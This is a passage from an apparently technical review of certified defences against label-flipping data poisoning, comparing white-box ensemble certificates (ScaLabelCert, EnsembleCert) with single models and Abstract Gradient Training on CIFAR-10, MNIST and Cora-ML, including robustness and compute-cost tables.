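With more than two classes, finding the fewest flips that would produce one particular class is again NP-hard. ScaLabelCert instead calculates a lower bound, which is enough for a guarantee, and an upper bound from an actual attack. In Mohgaonkar and colleagues' tests, the two bounds for the ensemble were nearly identical. For a standalone model, only the easiest class to reach matters, and ScaLabelCert finds the exact number of flips.

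### The results with few and many groups

Mohgaonkar and colleagues trained their base classifiers on the features that Levine and Feizi had learned from unlabelled images. With strongly regularised kernel regression, they got these medians:

| Dataset | λ | Groups | Median flips | Groups | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 219 | 1,000 | 173 |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 12 | 356 | 1,200 | 82 |

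A black-box certificate for ten groups can cover at most five label flips, and covering 219 would take at least 438 groups. Most of the guarantee therefore comes from the number of flips needed to change each vote. If all ten CIFAR-10 classifiers agree, an attacker has to change five or six votes, so 220 flips is about 40 per vote, or less than 1% of the 5,000 labels in each group.

However, the 173 flips for 1,000 groups fall short of the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached in 2020 with the same features and only a black-box certificate. They used linear layers, which did better on small groups than strongly regularised kernel regression. On MNIST, they reached 645 flips with 3,000 groups. The newer figures also look slightly better because Mohgaonkar and colleagues calculated their medians over correctly classified images only, while Levine and Feizi counted all test images. White-box certification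 makes ten groups far more useful, but it has not surpassed the best large ensembles on median robustness.

With weak regularisation (λ = 0.01) on CIFAR-10, the median rose almost in proportion to the number of groups. The trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. A weakly regularised classifier can change its vote after a few flips even if its group is large, so the black-box assumption is nearly correct.

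For kernel SVMs on CIFAR-10, and on the 1s and 7s of MNIST, the median hardly depended on the number of groups until the groups became very small. A rough estimate explains why. If an attacker has to flip a share f of a group's n/k labels to change its vote, and the winner leads by a share p − q of the votes, the total number of flips is about

k(p − q)/2 × fn/k = fn(p − q)/2.

The number of groups cancels out of the estimate, because doubling it doubles the number of votes the attacker has to change but halves the flips needed for each. Once a group is so small that one flip changes its vote, the white-box certificate is no better than the black-box one. The estimate also assumes that f and p − q stay the same as k changes, which is not always true. With kernel SVMs on all ten MNIST digits, the median fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

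### One model against its own ensemble

If splitting the data adds nothing to the guarantee, the defender may not need an ensemble. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that a single model trained on all the data often had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of models of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, a single kernel SVM had some certified accuracy against 1,000 flipped labels (2% of the total), whereas black-box voting with 1,000 groups cannot certify against more than 500. On the 1s and 7s of MNIST, a single kernel regression model had nearly 80% certified accuracy at an attack size where the best ensemble of such models, which used ten groups, had none.

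One reason is that voting ignores how confident each classifier is. Suppose every training label has the same influence, and three groups favour A by 3, 3 and 39 labels. An attacker can change the votes of the first two groups with two flips each, so four flips overturn the ensemble despite the third group's large margin. A single kernel SVM with a small C adds up all the labels and favours A by 45, so the attacker needs 23 flips.

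This advantage doesn't always hold. Gosch and colleagues compared LabelCert's single model with their own voting ensemble, which had only a black-box certificate, on a two-class version of Cora-ML. With 5% of labels flipped, certified accuracy was 66.5% for the ensemble and 68.7% for the single model, a difference well within the variation between runs. With 10% flipped, the ensemble had the higher certified accuracy, at 36.2% compared with 32.6%.

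### Whether fewer groups cost less

Mohgaonkar and colleagues present small ensembles as a way to avoid training many networks. For the kernel methods they tested, though, having fewer groups does not reduce the computation for training. A kernel SVM with a small C needs no training, because its weights are all equal. Kernel regression has to solve a system of equations for each group, and the standard method takes on the order of (n/k)³ operations for n/k examples. For all k groups, that comes to

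k × (n/k)³ = n³/k².

Using 10 groups instead of 1,000 therefore multiplies this part of the computation by 10,000. The table compares this estimate for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with the estimated knapsack work, ignoring constant factors, and with the certification times Mohgaonkar and colleagues measured.

| Groups | Images per group | Solving all groups, estimated operations | Knapsack per test image, estimated steps | Certification per test image, measured |
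|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 1.25 trillion | 1,000 | – |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50 billion | 25,000 | 5 seconds |
| 500 | 100 | 500 million | 2.5 million | just under 2 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 | 125 million | 10 million | – |

The measured times rise with the number of groups, even though solving the equations takes less computation. They include training but exclude calculating the similarities, which ran on graphics processors. The other steps ran on ordinary processors, and solving the equations took a negligible share of the time. By the same estimate, even 1.25 trillion operations are only enough to pass about 2,200 images through the feature extractor, whereas the knapsack has to be solved again for every test image.

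Fewer groups therefore make certification much faster. At the measured speeds, certifying 10,000 test images one after another would take about 14 hours with 50 groups and up to two weeks with 500. On MNIST, the time per image ranged from 8 seconds to about 4 minutes. A more efficient program could probably remove much of the difference, since a modern processor can do 2.5 million simple steps in well under a second. The defender could also skip the upper bounds, which are not needed for a guarantee.

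Memory can be a tighter limit than computation. Storing the similarities within k groups takes n²/k numbers. For CIFAR-10, that is 250 million with ten groups and 2.5 billion with a single model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues considered the single model too demanding for kernel regression, so they tested it only on the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s.

For CIFAR-10, it should be possible to avoid both the memory and the computation requirements. The wide network used for that dataset has no non-linear activations, so its similarity measure is essentially the dot product of two images' features. Kernel regression then gives the same result as regularised linear regression, which only requires solving a system with about as many unknowns as there are features, 512 for Levine and Feizi's extractor. This shortcut does not work for kernels in general.

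The number of groups makes little difference to the computation needed for prediction. Each base classifier compares the test image with every training image in its group, so there are 50,000 comparisons in total however the images are divided. With 512 features, these take about 26 million multiplications, 5% of what the extractor uses for one image, so the prediction ratio is about 1.05 for either 10 or 1,000 groups. Using fewer groups would save far more computation if each base classifier were a separate full-size network, but the defender would then need good white-box certificates for ordinary networks.

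### Networks of ordinary width

ScaLabelCert's results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. According to Sabanayagam and colleagues, the output of a network whose narrowest layer has width w differs from that of its kernel version by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. Ignoring the constant, the bound is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of one million. Nobody has worked out the constant, so a defender can't tell whether a particular network is wide enough. The defender can avoid the problem by predicting with the kernel method, but may lose accuracy. Gosch and colleagues note that the settings that make ScaLabelCert fast also reduce accuracy on clean data.

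Another approach certifies ordinary networks by tracking how poisoning could affect them during training. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, introduced Abstract Gradient Training, the method behind the certificates for retinal scans. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each training step, it calculates how far poisoned examples could push each weight and widens the limits accordingly. After training, a prediction is safe if the predicted class has the highest score for every set of weights within the limits.

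Suppose each example can push a weight up or down by at most 1, and training averages these pushes over a batch of 100, then multiplies the average by a learning rate of 0.1. Five poisoned examples can change the average by at most 0.1, so the limits on the weight widen by 0.01 in each direction. After 100 steps, they have widened by at least 1. In practice they widen faster, because uncertainty about the weights also makes the effect of clean examples uncertain. With a batch of 1,000, each step would widen the limits by only a tenth as much.

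The simplest version takes at most four times as many operations as ordinary training, and Sosnin and colleagues found that it usually took less than twice as long. A tighter version multiplies the computation by roughly the number of layers times their width, which is about 500 for five layers of 100 units.

The limits from Abstract Gradient Training are often too wide to be useful, because the method assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no real attack could achieve. It also allows the attacker to poison the stated number of examples in every batch. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often needed larger batches or fewer epochs than usual, and the results were weaker for deeper networks. In a test on MNIST label flips, the method never outperformed Deep Partition Aggregation with 3,000 models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training with ScaLabelCert on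 CIFAR-10, using similar but not identical models, and ScaLabelCert certified much higher accuracy.

Even so, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used these bounds to apply EnsembleCert to base classifiers of ordinary width. The bounds show only whether a prediction survives a given number of flips, so the researchers increased the number until the check failed. This took so much computation that they tested only a few groups on CIFAR-10. The certificates were still much stronger than black-box ones for the same ensembles.

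Abstract Gradient Training can also cover inserted examples if the defender caps each example's effect on an update. The published EnsembleCert results cover only label flips. The voting calculation would also work for altered inputs if the defender knew how many altered inputs a base classifier could withstand. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe calculating that number efficiently as an open problem.
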